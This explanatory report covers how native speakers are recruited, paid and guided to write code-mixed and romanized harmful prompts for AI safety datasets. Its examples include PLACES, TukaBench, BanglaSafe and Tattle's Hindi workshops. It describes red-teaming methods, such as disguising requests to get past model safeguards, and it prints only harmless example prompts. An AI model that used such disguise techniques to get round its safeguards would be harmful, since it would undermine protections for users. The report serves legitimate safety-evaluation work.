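# Having native speakers write code-mixed and romanized harmful prompts for AI safety datasets

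## What are code-mixed and romanized harmful prompts, and who needs them?

A harmful prompt is a request that a safe AI model should refuse or answer with care. Researchers and companies write thousands of these prompts to train models to handle them and to test whether the training worked. Most of this work is in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, over 90% of which covered only English. Prompts in other languages are often translated from English. But people who speak two languages often mix both in one sentence (code-mixing) or write languages such as Hindi, Bangla or Arabic in Latin letters (romanization). Developers who want to know how a model will respond to these people need harmful prompts that look like their messages.

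### One request in four forms

Code-mixing means using words or phrases from two or more languages in one message, often in one sentence. Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters instead of its native script, such as Devanagari for Hindi or Bengali script for Bangla (also called Bengali). A person can do either without the other, for example by mixing English words into Hindi while keeping the Hindi in Devanagari, or by romanizing a sentence that has no English words. A harmless request from someone locked out of the house shows the difference.

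| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| English | I've lost my key and the door is locked. How do I get in? |
| Hindi in Devanagari | मेरी चाबी खो गई है और दरवाज़े पर ताला लगा है। अंदर कैसे जाऊँ? |
| Romanized Hindi | meri chabi kho gayi hai aur darwaze par tala laga hai. andar kaise jaun? |
| Hindi-English mix, romanized | meri key kho gayi hai aur door locked hai, andar kaise jaun? |

The romanized line has the same words as the Devanagari line, written in Latin letters. The mixed line uses the English words "key", "door" and "locked" with Hindi grammar. Even "key" takes the feminine *meri*, because *chabi*, the Hindi word for key, is feminine. Romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, so another speaker might well write *chaabi* or *gyi*.

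Code-mixing and romanization often go together, but not in every language. According to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), people who mix Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu with English often romanize the message because that is easier to type, whereas Chinese, Japanese and Korean usually stay in their own scripts when mixed. A team working on Korean may therefore need code-mixed prompts but hardly any romanized ones.

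Mixing also depends on the occasion. Linguists use the word register for the variety of a language that a speaker picks for a situation, such as newspaper prose or a text to a friend. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) introduces BanglaSafe, a set of 879 prompts about harms found in Bangladesh, and treats Banglish as its own register. The paper describes Banglish, which is casual Bangla full of English words, as the way young Bangladeshis actually text and chat. The same young person would write to a ministry in a very different Bangla, so a request for prompts "in Bangla" doesn't specify which register to use.

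### How common is this writing?

Counts of romanized messages from real use are scarce, and some of the best come from a maternal health service. For *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with an Indian nonprofit that takes questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp. From about 133,000 conversations they drew 3,153 single messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Of these, 1,774 (56%) were romanized. The share rises to 63% without the 321 English messages, since English is normally written in Latin letters anyway. It also varied widely by language. People used Latin letters in 702 of 860 Hindi messages and 383 of 523 Telugu ones, but in only 165 of 418 Marathi ones.

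One of the messages reads *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* ("In the eighth month, what should one do and not do?"). It is both romanized and code-mixed, and the word for "what" appears in two spellings, *kya* and *ky*.

Khullar and colleagues tested whether language models could sort such messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. Human annotators supplied the correct labels. On a check sample of 200 messages, annotators working separately chose the same label 87.5% of the time. This rate is called inter-annotator agreement, and researchers often correct it for agreement expected by chance. Measured against the human labels, the models did worse on romanized messages, by 8.6% on average across models and languages.

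The 56% describes the sample and may not describe the service's traffic, because the team stratified the sample to include every language and message length. Khullar and colleagues nonetheless apply it to all 41 million people the nonprofit has reached since 2014, which gives about 23 million romanizing users. They then apply the 8.6% to those users and get nearly 2 million extra errors. This estimate assumes that each person sends one message and that a language model sorts every message, so it is best taken as an illustration of scale.

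The penalty for romanized text looks real. To check whether people who romanize just ask harder questions, the team had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, a mostly English set of medical conversations, into all six languages, in both native script and romanized form. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. This test used text generated by GPT-4o rather than messages typed by patients.

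None of these mothers was asking for anything harmful, so the study is evidence about how people write and how well models handle that writing, but not about refusals. The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) reports that code-mixed prompts weaken safety alignment, although not every comparison shows this.

### Training a model and testing one

Builders of a safety dataset usually start from a list of hazard categories, the types of harm the dataset must cover. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons with twelve such categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and defamation. They expect the results to be used by companies that develop models, companies that build products on them, and the standards bodies and policymakers who write the rules. All three groups need prompts for testing. Developers also need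 prompts for training, and a good training set differs from a good test set.

Training can mean teaching the model itself how to respond, or building a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers want many varied prompts for both. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for Bangla on 7,172 requests, each written in Bengali script, in romanized form, and in a form mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, for a total of 21,516 prompts. They then trained smaller versions on one form at a time and scored them on all three using macro-F1, which averages the guard's accuracy over four severity labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 100.

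| Training prompts | Score on Bengali script | Score on mixed | Score on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A developer who buys prompts in native script cannot assume that a guard trained on them will also work on prompts in Latin letters. The score of 84.4 may overstate how well the guard handles romanized Bangla as people really type it, because the same software romanized both the training prompts and the test prompts.

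A varied dataset also needs harmless requests. A guard model trained on romanized Bangla only in dangerous requests might flag Bangla just for being written in Latin letters. Published safety datasets contain few benign prompts, so Kabir and colleagues turned 2,881 negative product reviews into customer complaints to use as harmless examples.

In a training set of this size a few clumsy prompts probably do little damage. In a test every prompt goes into the score. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer:

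attack success rate = 100 × (unsafe answers ÷ all harmful prompts tested)

The rate of unsafe answers depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Islam and colleagues ran their prompts through 18 models and got a rate of 53.6% when they included partly harmful answers, but 14.7% when they counted only fully harmful ones. Choi and colleagues separately count irrelevant replies from models that misunderstood the question, because these replies are not unsafe but don't show that the model recognised the danger. Some models barely understand romanized prompts, so a tester who doesn't count such replies separately can mistake a failure to understand for caution.

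A test also has to be balanced, realistic and secret. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues describe two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 per hazard category. Within a category, some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. Fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts to judge whether they were realistic. MLCommons gives developers one set for practice and keeps the other confidential, because a developer who has seen the prompts can tune a model to pass them. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to see whether scores drop on previously unseen prompts.

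Academic test sets rarely stay secret. Kabir and colleagues built their corpus from product reviews and five published safety sets, including BanglaSafe, and used about 70% of it for training. This was a sensible use of scarce material, and they were careful to keep all versions of a prompt together in either the training or the test split. But BanglaSafe had appeared only two months earlier, and a guard model trained on part of it can no longer be tested fairly on the whole set. Whoever pays for new prompts should probably decide beforehand whether they are for training or testing.

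### Three ways to get them

A native-authored prompt is one that a speaker of the language writes from scratch rather than translating an English original. One native speaker wrote 309 of the BanglaSafe prompts this way, some in Bangla and some in English, drawing on Bangladeshi court reporting and aid groups' case files.

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected prompts on a larger scale through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. They recruited 524 people, mostly students, through four universities in India, Nigeria and Ghana, where people commonly blend local languages with English. The participants typed prompts into image generators, checked the resulting images, and submitted the prompts that had produced harmful ones. They contributed 20,553 different prompts. Because these were written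 for image models, most describe scenes. Few would work for a chatbot, though the method would be easier to reuse.

A converted prompt starts as an English or native-script prompt, which people or machines then translate, code-mix or romanize. Kabir and colleagues used only software for this and acknowledge that nobody checked the converted prompts by hand.

The remaining method is to have a machine draft the prompts and native speakers correct them. A system built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the other 570 BanglaSafe prompts, and native speakers checked them line by line, revising any that had the wrong register, were not really harmful or were culturally implausible. Native speakers do less in XL-SafetyBench, where they mostly choose between machine-written requests. For each type of harm, a language model writes 16 candidates, a second model scores them and keeps the best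 four, and two native speakers rank those four to select three. For *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized instructions in four Indian languages mixed with English, four annotators checked the generated text. *Indi-RomCoM* warns that its method may still miss habits of real typists, such as spelling that varies with pronunciation and mixing languages within a single word (*filmein*, for instance, is the English "film" with a Hindi plural ending).

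Some collections produce their prompts in more than one way. LinguaSafe combines translated, adapted and natively written prompts in twelve languages, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

Anyone who needs such prompts mainly has to decide whether native speakers should write them from the start or whether converting existing prompts is good enough. The choice depends partly on what people ask for. Choi and colleagues give the example of frauds built on *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that Korean tenants pay in place of monthly rent. Translating English prompts will not produce a prompt about such a fraud. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts in twelve English safety collections for the Bengali terms that name their local harms and found only one occurrence. The choice also depends on how people write and whether software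 can imitate it closely enough for the purpose.

Besides being cheap, conversion produces the same request in every form, so a researcher can attribute a change in the model's behaviour to the form. A prompt written directly in Banglish has no English version to compare it with unless somebody makes one.

For its Hindi prompts, MLCommons allowed its main suppliers to combine machine translation with human revision. It also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to produce 1,000 prompts in each of two hazard categories, hate and sex-related crimes, because of the known limits of machine translation and of a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking India. Tattle produced them with the help of social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers.

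## Who writes the prompts, and what does it cost?

A person who writes harmful prompts for a bilingual dataset has to type the way the AI's users will type, invent believable requests and work on an unpleasant subject for days or weeks. Few research teams employ many such people. Teams have hired subject experts, students, freelancers and outside suppliers, asked for volunteers, and sometimes written the prompts themselves. The choice largely determines whose way of writing gets into the dataset.

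### Where the writers come from

Experts know how a harm comes about. A social worker who has handled abuse cases, for example, has probably heard the threats first-hand, which is unlikely for a 20-year-old student. But experts are scarce and have other jobs. Tattle's expert group, all native or fluent Hindi speakers, wrote its prompts in online sessions over two months (Tattle, 2024). It produced 2,000 prompts, and the AILuminate benchmark needed 24,000.

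MLCommons bought those 24,000 prompts from outside suppliers. Ghosh and colleagues describe the tender. More than 25 candidates came forward or came through existing contacts. MLCommons asked six for a full proposal and an interview, and six of its members scored the proposals on five criteria, including cost. Three suppliers won contracts and delivered roughly 8,000 prompts each. They had to declare each prompt's original language and whether a language model had written or translated any part of it. A buyer of mixed or romanized prompts should probably ask for the same declaration, because a buyer who can't read the language is unlikely to spot machine output sold as native writing. Ghosh and colleagues explain how MLCommons chose the suppliers, but not who wrote the prompts at each one.

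Freelance marketplaces let researchers hire in many languages at once. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in seven African languages with prompts meant to get past safety training. They found two native speakers per language on Upwork, one such marketplace. Anthropic used both Upwork and MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, for an English study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

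Volunteers can produce a great deal when they like the project. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a year-long effort in which 2,997 people from 110 countries contributed 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Those prompts were ordinary instructions, and people may be less willing to volunteer to write threats. The results of open contests also depend heavily on who takes part. In Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest that used the same kind of interface as PLACES (the image-generator project from the previous section), 104 people submitted 2,396 different prompts. Rastogi and colleagues compared the two collections and found that a single contributor had supplied much of the contest's material.

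A researcher who speaks the language can also write the prompts, much as a single native speaker did for part of BanglaSafe. This is cheap because the researcher already draws a salary, and a researcher also understands the hazard categories. But the prompts are then limited to what one educated person can imagine.

MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes more than 7,000 newer prompts from four places in the Asia-Pacific, each combining text with an image. Researchers at partner institutions, such as the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Seoul National University, write the prompts and have other people from the same culture check them. According to the article, each English prompt has a translation into at least one local language, such as Hindi or Tamil, so much of the wording evidently began in English. A second project page, MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*,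 emphasises that the prompts "are not simply translated from English", which is fair as a description of the ideas, since they come from people who know the place. The project also aims to include prompts written directly in regional dialects.

TukaBench was built in a similar way. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 prompts in English about African situations, and native speakers of the seven languages then corrected and adapted machine translations of them. Prompts by local authors may therefore not have been written in the authors' native languages. Anyone choosing a dataset for its natural mixing should ask which language the prompts were first written in.

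### Testing for the right skill

Screening is mostly for fluency. Akinode and colleagues wanted native speakers with translation or annotation experience who would stay for several weeks, and all the translators they hired had at least a bachelor's degree. For the code-mixed prompts, they wanted documented fluency in both English and the African language. They hired only one person per language for this work, reasoning that code-mixing depends on a speaker's own feel for both languages and that there is no reference text two people could agree on.

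This argument has some merit, because two speakers can mix the same sentence differently and both sound natural. But one person decided what natural mixing of Yorùbá and English looks like in all 343 prompts. At the rate the team paid, a second speaker from another town or generation would have cost less than $140.

Fluency is also the wrong thing to test if the aim is romanized text, because a professional Hindi translator may write excellent Devanagari and rarely text in Latin letters. The Aya red-teaming dataset, an influential early collection from the AI company Cohere and its research lab, came closer to a suitable test. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), "compensated native speakers" wrote the dataset's harmful prompts in eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Filipino. On the form, each writer was asked to name the dialect, to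 write in alphabets that were common for the language and familiar to the writer, and to name those alphabets afterwards. Writers also had to translate each prompt into English without Google Translate. The translations were useful in themselves, and a writer who struggled with them would probably have been easy to spot.

The writers produced 7,419 prompts, or about 900 per language. Hindi speakers wrote all 915 Hindi prompts in Latin letters. For their 2024 experiments, Aakanksha and colleagues used Google Translate to convert these prompts to Devanagari, so they didn't test how models handled the romanized versions.

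A cheap way to screen candidates would be to ask them for a few harmless messages, written exactly as they would send them to a friend, and have another speaker read them. This tests the writing habit the dataset depends on and lets the team see early how much candidates differ.

### Whose speech is missing

Every recruitment method misses some people. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the students they recruited through universities were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. Volunteers can be just as unrepresentative. In *All Languages Matter* (2025), which isn't a safety project, over 46% of the volunteers were aged 18 to 25 and only about a quarter were women. Over 80% were native or bilingual speakers, so most would have passed a language test, and the imbalance would have remained.

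Official exercises tend to draw participants from institutions. *Red Teaming for Trust* describes a challenge held in late 2024 with 54 participants representing academic and research institutions in nine countries. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, published by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists English and Hindi as the languages India's partner tested. Hundreds of millions of people in India speak neither language at home. If the nine countries sent similar numbers, India had perhaps six participants.

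Freelance sites are probably no better in this respect. A freelancer needs an account, a way to receive dollars and enough English to read the job description. The women who romanized their questions to the Indian maternal health service would be hard to reach by any of these routes. How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Students may write realistic prompts about online harassment or cheating in exams, but they are less likely to know how a moneylender threatens a farmer.

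Class and schooling presumably also affect how people mix languages. Someone educated in English can switch languages for a whole clause, while someone with little English may use only the English words that everyone around them uses. A dataset written entirely by graduates could contain more English per sentence than a chatbot's users would type. None of these projects measured this, and it would be worth checking against real messages.

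### How PLACES recruited its students

Rastogi and colleagues tried to avoid the biggest cities. In India they chose Mangalore, in the southern state of Karnataka, and Phagwara, in the northern state of Punjab, partly because people in the two regions speak different languages. In Africa they chose Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana, where team members already had contacts. Neither is a national capital.

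Each of the four universities signed a contract to recruit up to 200 students over 18 and up to 15 faculty members as supervisors. Together they were to generate 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. The supervisors gave the students daily feedback and checked their submissions, and the research team met the supervisors every week.

The universities received an average of $120 to $150 per participant and supervisor, and could decide how to distribute the money. The two universities in India kept a fixed group of students, set weekly quotas and paid each student a fixed amount. The two in Africa paid per prompt and added other rewards, such as certificates or internet data.

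| Site | Pay | Prompt-image pairs | Different prompts | Identified submitters | Prompts per submitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | Fixed | 7,536 | 5,547 | 140 | unclear |
| Punjab | Fixed | 6,886 | 5,286 | 120 | 44 |
| Ghana | Per prompt | 6,565 | 4,977 | 81 | 61 |
| Nigeria | Per prompt | 5,152 | 4,805 | 183 | 26 |

The last column is calculated by division. It has no figure for Karnataka because more than 140 students may have taken part there. A processing error left 58% of the Karnataka records without a submitter's name or number, so the project's total of 524 people is also a minimum.

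The project collected 26,139 prompt-image pairs. There are more pairs than prompts because students could mark several images as harmful for the same prompt. Rastogi and colleagues report 20,553 different prompts in their table but 20,533 in their text, and one of these looks like a typing error. The four sites' counts add up to 62 more than the table's total, probably because students at different sites sometimes typed the same prompt. Every site came close to or exceeded its target of 5,000 prompts, so the project succeeded in getting a large number of prompts from places that safety research usually ignores.

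PLACES worked less well as a way of getting mixed-language prompts. Language-identification software detected mixing within the sentence in only 20% of its prompts, compared with 42.2% in the Adversarial Nibbler contest, even though an estimated 57% of the contest's participants were in North America. PLACES did contain more prompts written wholly in other languages and a wider range of language pairs, and one prolific contributor may account for much of the contest's figure. Rastogi and colleagues also note that all their sessions and materials were in English, which may have encouraged students to write in English.

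The mixing could also be slight. One of their harmless examples, which begins "An image of some group of dabbobi", is an English sentence with one Hausa noun, *dabbobi* ("animals"). The locked-out person's message, by contrast, uses Hindi grammar with English nouns. A team that wants mixed prompts has to ask for mixing, preferably in instructions that are themselves mixed, because recruiting in a bilingual city doesn't guarantee it.

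### What one prompt costs

Rastogi and colleagues don't give a price per prompt, but the contract terms allow an estimate. With 200 students and 15 supervisors, a site has 215 people to pay:

215 × $120 ÷ 5,000 = $5.16 per prompt

215 × $150 ÷ 5,000 = $6.45 per prompt

This gives about $5.20 to $6.50 for each prompt. The estimate is based on the largest number of people the contract allowed, not on an invoice, so the real figure may have been lower. In Ghana only 81 people submitted prompts. If there were also 15 supervisors and everyone received the average payment, a prompt there cost about $2.30 to $2.90. But the university may have received the full amount and shared it among fewer people, in which case the cost didn't fall and the students were paid more.

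The estimate covers paying a student to think of an idea, try it on several image generators, look through 12 images at a time and answer four questions about each submission. It also covers the supervisors' checks. It leaves out the research team's salaries, the engineers and the platform, the computing for the images, further review, and the counsellor the project budgeted for in Punjab.

Review can cost as much as writing. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study with participants in the United States, used 1,614 paid hours for attacking models and 1,622 for annotating the results. If a text project split its hours the same way and paid everyone the same rate, a prompt that cost $6 to write would cost about $12 with review, not counting salaries or software.

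The price also depends on which prompts the buyer can use. Only a fifth of the PLACES prompts were code-mixed, so a buyer who wanted only those would have paid about $26 to $32 for each one. Such a buyer would have told the students to mix languages, so the figure mainly shows how expensive it is to leave out that instruction.

Correcting machine output costs much less. Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers $0.50 for each machine-translated prompt they corrected (post-editing). For the code-mixed set, a language model combined the English prompt with the corrected translation, and a bilingual reviewer received $0.40 to rewrite any parts that sounded wrong. Each mixed prompt therefore cost $0.90 in payments to native speakers.

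At these rates, about 6,560 prompts in African languages, including mixed ones, cost roughly $3,250 in such payments. Labelling models' answers cost another $900, with three people in each of six languages labelling 250 answers each at $0.20 per answer. A single PLACES site cost $25,800 to $32,250 at the contract maximum.

The $0.90 for conversion doesn't include writing the English original, so the comparison makes conversion look cheaper than it is. But a team can reuse the original in every language. If an original costs $6 to write and the team converts it into six languages, it adds $1 to each version, for a total of $1.90, which is still about a third of the PLACES price. A team can spread the cost of a prompt composed in Banglish this way only by having it translated, which makes it the original for a new set of converted prompts.

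TukaBench calls its translations human translation, but the translators worked from machine drafts. Translating from scratch would presumably take longer and cost more than $0.50 at the same hourly earnings. Conversion by software alone, as in the Bangla guard-model corpus, requires no payment to native speakers. The only remaining cost is computing, which is presumably very low for a sentence or two.

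### By the prompt or by the hour

Part of the saving comes from low wages. Akinode and colleagues report how long the post-editing took, so the hourly earnings are easy to work out.

| Task | Payment | Time | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a machine translation | $0.50 | 4–6 minutes | $5.00–7.50 |
| Correct it and adapt it to the local culture | $0.50 | 7–10 minutes | $3.00–4.30 |

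One translator per language corrected and adapted all 343 African-written prompts. At the reported speed, each translator worked 40 to 57 hours for $171.50. In the 2022 study, Anthropic paid its Upwork workers at least $20 an hour. At that wage, correcting and adapting one prompt would cost between $2.30 and $3.30, so conversion with careful native review would save less compared with paying $5 or $6 for a new prompt.

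The flat rate also paid translators about 40% less per hour for adaptation than for plain correction. Adaptation is where a native speaker's knowledge matters most, since it means replacing a Western school, bank or politician with one that local people would recognise. The lower pay gave translators a financial reason to do the minimum, such as changing only a city's name. The team checked ten prompts in every batch to guard against this, but a higher rate for the harder work of adaptation would have been a more direct solution.

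Paying per prompt lets the buyer know the total in advance, avoids the need to monitor working hours, and allows writers to fit the work around a job or their studies. It suits tasks like post-editing, where each item takes a fairly predictable amount of time. Writing from scratch is much less predictable. A good idea can take half an hour, while small variations on an old one take seconds, so writers who repeat themselves earn the most.

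Red teaming adds a further problem. PLACES students who were paid per prompt presumably earned nothing for attempts that produced no harmful image, so they would earn less per hour when the models had better safeguards.

Hourly pay removes this pressure, but the buyer carries the risk of slow work and needs a way to track time. The fixed payments with weekly quotas in Karnataka and Punjab were a compromise. Students knew how much they would earn over the 12 weeks, and the university could roughly predict how many prompts it would get.

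PLACES used fixed pay at two sites and pay per prompt at two others, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the payment scheme, because the sites also differed in country, language, supervisors and number of students. The choice of scheme also can't explain the large differences between the sites in Ghana and Nigeria, which both paid per prompt. Submitters averaged 61 prompts in Ghana and 26 in Nigeria. In Ghana, 21% of submissions came with a written explanation of a harm or tactic that the form's standard options didn't cover, compared with 0.3% in Nigeria.

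A team can pay per prompt and still guarantee a decent wage if it times the task first:

payment per prompt = hourly wage × minutes per prompt ÷ 60

To earn $8 an hour, writers must be paid $1.20 for a task that takes nine minutes. The time estimate should come from a trial with a few writers, including slow ones, and should count failed attempts, breaks and reading the instructions. If the estimate is too low, writers will earn less than the promised wage.

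### What counts as fair, and who says what they paid

Setting the wage is the harder decision. The STAR researchers paid participants, all of whom lived in the United States, at least the local living wage. That rule is harder to apply to a dataset whose writers live in Kano, Addis Ababa and London, because they would earn very different amounts for the same prompt. Supporters of local rates can argue that $20 an hour in a poor region might draw teachers and nurses away from their work, and that lower rates let a small university team cover more languages. Supporters of a single rate can argue that the developer gets the same benefit from each prompt, and that reading and writing abuse is no easier in a cheap city.

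A local living wage seems a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't justify paying only that much. It is hard to judge whether TukaBench met this minimum, because a wage of $3 an hour buys different amounts in each of the countries where people speak these seven languages, and Akinode and colleagues don't compare their rates with any local standard.

Rewards other than money favour some writers over others. The volunteers who contributed most to *All Languages Matter* became co-authors. Co-authorship is worth a lot to a doctoral student but almost nothing to a shopkeeper, so offering it probably makes the pool of writers even more academic. The internet data that some PLACES students received is useful to almost anyone, but students need a connection to do the work, so some of the data only reimburses them for an expense.

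Readers can rarely find out what the writers were paid. Aakanksha and colleagues call their writers "compensated", but when describing how they built the dataset, they don't give the rate, the number of writers or where they recruited them. Ghosh and colleagues chose suppliers partly on cost but list no prices in their account of the purchase, perhaps because suppliers consider them confidential. There is no mention of pay on MLCommons' pages about the Asia-Pacific prompts. The STAR researchers give the wage standard and the hours, but not the amounts paid.

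Only PLACES and TukaBench provide enough figures to estimate what a prompt cost. PLACES gives average payments but not hours, so readers can't calculate what the students earned per hour. TukaBench gives rates for every task but times only for the post-editing. A reviewer of its code-mixed prompts had to finish one every 4.8 minutes to make $5 an hour.

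## How do writers get from a hazard definition to a prompt?

People who write harmful prompts usually receive a definition of a hazard, such as hate or fraud, and have to turn it into messages that a real person might type. The fullest public account of this process is Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), which covers the 2,000 Hindi prompts that MLCommons commissioned for AILuminate. It is more useful as a guide to the writing task than as a source of romanized prompts, because whenever the expert writers typed in English or Latin letters, a translator converted that text into Devanagari.

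### The brief and the workshops

MLCommons supplied definitions of the hazards and a set of personas, the kinds of user a prompt should imitate. Tattle chose hate as one hazard because it had already built datasets of online abuse. The experts voted on the second hazard from a list of five, and most who voted chose sex-related crimes.

Tattle looked for people who belonged to, worked with or campaigned for communities that often face hate. It also wanted people who had worked with perpetrators or who studied "dark creativity", the use of imagination to predict what a malicious person might do. Most of the 24 experts it recruited had worked with Tattle before.

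Staff first spoke to each expert separately to explain the task and the client. The group then met for six online workshops in Hindi, three for each hazard, between 18 September and 15 October 2024. Each lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The first opened with 40 minutes on ground rules, language models, prompts and benchmarks, leaving 20 to 50 minutes for everything else. After that, the experts split into groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator, and typed their prompts into a shared document. Some joined by phone and sent their prompts over WhatsApp.

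The hate exercise began with the question "Can you generate prompts that are hateful or might elicit a hateful response?" Experts who got stuck could consult a list of slurs and stereotypes that Tattle had compiled from earlier datasets. In the second workshop, they tried to write requests that looked innocent but might draw a hateful answer, and produced more than 150. In the third, Tattle showed them samples from the first two and asked for more complicated prompts.

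Experts received a fixed fee per workshop, so unlike writers paid per prompt, they lost no money by spending half an hour explaining a local custom.

### Why the definitions had to change for India

Tattle Civic Tech found that MLCommons' definition of hate left a lot of room for interpretation, so it started from the United Nations' definition, which covers attacks on people because of who they are. It then listed the identities that matter in India, including caste, tribe and region. In the finished set, 228 hate prompts target a religion, 178 target women, 135 target LGBTQ people and 131 target a caste.

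MLCommons also showed Tattle some Hindi prompts from another supplier. Several of the hate prompts were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India, and Tattle concluded that the supplier had translated them from American English. Tattle also found the Hindi far too formal. Tattle was judging a rival's work and knew whose it was, but anyone can check which groups a prompt mentions. MLCommons lists its own comparison of the two sets as forthcoming.

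Sex-related crimes were harder to define. MLCommons listed offences such as assault, harassment and trafficking, but gave no general principle to help writers with new cases. Indian law didn't provide one either. It doesn't treat marital rape as an offence, and it defines rape as something a man does to a woman. Tattle therefore told the experts to write about any act they believed was, or should be, a crime in India. Facilitators noted disagreements about this but didn't let the group debate them. Tattle also added acid attacks, caste honour killings and female foeticide.

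The experts changed another part of the definition themselves. MLCommons counts an answer as safe if it only gives facts about a crime. The experts pointed out that in India it is illegal to identify the victim of a sex crime or to reveal the sex of a baby before birth. After notorious rape cases, many people have searched online for the victim's name. Tattle therefore allowed prompts that ask for facts. A team that translated an English dataset would probably have missed this problem, since asking about the sex of an unborn baby is ordinary in much of the world.

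After the first workshop on sex-related crimes, staff noticed that the experts weren't thinking much about legality when they wrote. For the next workshop, staff replaced the legal framing with three simpler questions: who the offender and the target are and how they know each other, what kind of crime it is, and where it happens. Answering these questions gives the writer a situation, which is much closer to a prompt than a legal category is.

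### Why the personas felt unnatural

Tattle had to label its hate prompts as the work of a normal, unskilled or skilled user, where skill means being good at getting harmful responses from a model. The experts found it more natural to write as a victim or a perpetrator. A social worker may know how a violent husband talks, but has no particular reason to know how an experienced attacker would disguise a request to a chatbot. Two experts said they had based prompts on questions they had heard in gender-awareness training or while working with survivors and perpetrators.

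The experts' prompts about sex-related crimes were mostly plain questions, which fitted the unskilled persona, and staff rewrote some of them to fit the skilled one. The psychologists among the experts could invent clever ways to disguise a request, but even they weren't always sure how to tell a simple malicious user from an advanced one.

A benchmark needs some variety in how hard its prompts are to recognise as harmful, so MLCommons had a good reason to ask for personas. However, few people know both the harm and how to disguise a prompt about it. Experts can reasonably write the situation and leave the disguise to someone else, but then some of the wording isn't the expert's. In a mixed-language dataset, a disguise in textbook Hindi would sound odd around a casual message, so the expert should probably review the prompt after the disguise is added.

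Writing as a victim also helped the experts find problems that the benchmark doesn't measure. Some noticed that a model might recommend services in other countries when a user in India mentioned self-harm or domestic violence. MLCommons' standard would count such an answer as safe, though it is no use to the person asking.

### What discussion added

Besides prompts, the hate workshops gave Tattle a list of relationships and topics. The relationships included landlord, employer, neighbour and flatmate, and the topics included food, marriage, the army and affirmative action. The list helps a writer place prejudice in an everyday setting, where a prompt may not need slurs.

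In the first workshop on sex-related crimes, the experts kept to a small range of topics. Staff shared news coverage and case studies, and asked them to also think about films, songs, sport and politics. One expert mentioned regional songs with demeaning lyrics, whose style a user might ask a model to copy. Others described little-known forms of caste-based sexual violence in parts of India. According to Tattle, these came up only after much discussion, because the experts hadn't thought of them as material for prompts.

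For the last workshop, Tattle had one group of experts write prompts individually and another discuss ideas for prompts. Tattle's tables don't separate the two groups' prompts, so the case for discussion rests on the facilitators' impressions. These are believable, since people writing alone can't ask each other whether something happens where they live.

A group can also share a blind spot. Tattle says an overwhelming number of the prompts were about prejudice against minorities, which reflected the experts' work and Tattle's own. Only 14 hate prompts target men. Some experts wanted more transgender and queer people in any future round.

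### Who wrote the 2,014 prompts?

The experts supplied most of the ideas but wrote fewer than half of the finished prompts. The totals below come from Tattle's two tables, one for each hazard.

| How the prompt came about | Hate | Sex-related crimes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote all of it | 359 | 493 | 852 |
| Staff built it on a stereotype from an expert | 223 | – | 223 |
| Staff filled in a template | 419 | 274 | 693 |
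| Staff filled in a template from a language model | – | 83 | 83 |
| Staff wrote it | – | 96 | 96 |
| Staff varied the punctuation or symbols | – | 50 | 50 |
| A language model wrote it | – | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,013 | 2,014 |

Experts wrote 42% of the prompts in full. The share was 36% for hate and 49% for sex-related crimes. Another 39% came from templates, which are sentences with blanks to fill in. In a harmless romanized Hindi template, blanks might replace the person and the object in *mere bhai ne charger wapas nahi kiya* ("my brother hasn't returned the charger"). Filling them with ten people and ten objects would give 100 prompts.

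Templates take little effort, but they are less convenient in Hindi than in English because changing a noun can change other words in the sentence. In *meri behen ne kitab wapas nahi ki* ("my sister didn't return the book"), the words for "my" and "returned" are feminine to match *behen* and *kitab*. A program that only fills in blanks would miss these changes, so a speaker has to correct the results.

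A hundred prompts from one template also contain only one idea. If a model handles the template's wording badly, it may fail all 100, and its score will drop as if it had made 100 separate mistakes. The 852 prompts that experts wrote in full are probably much more varied than the 776 that came from templates.

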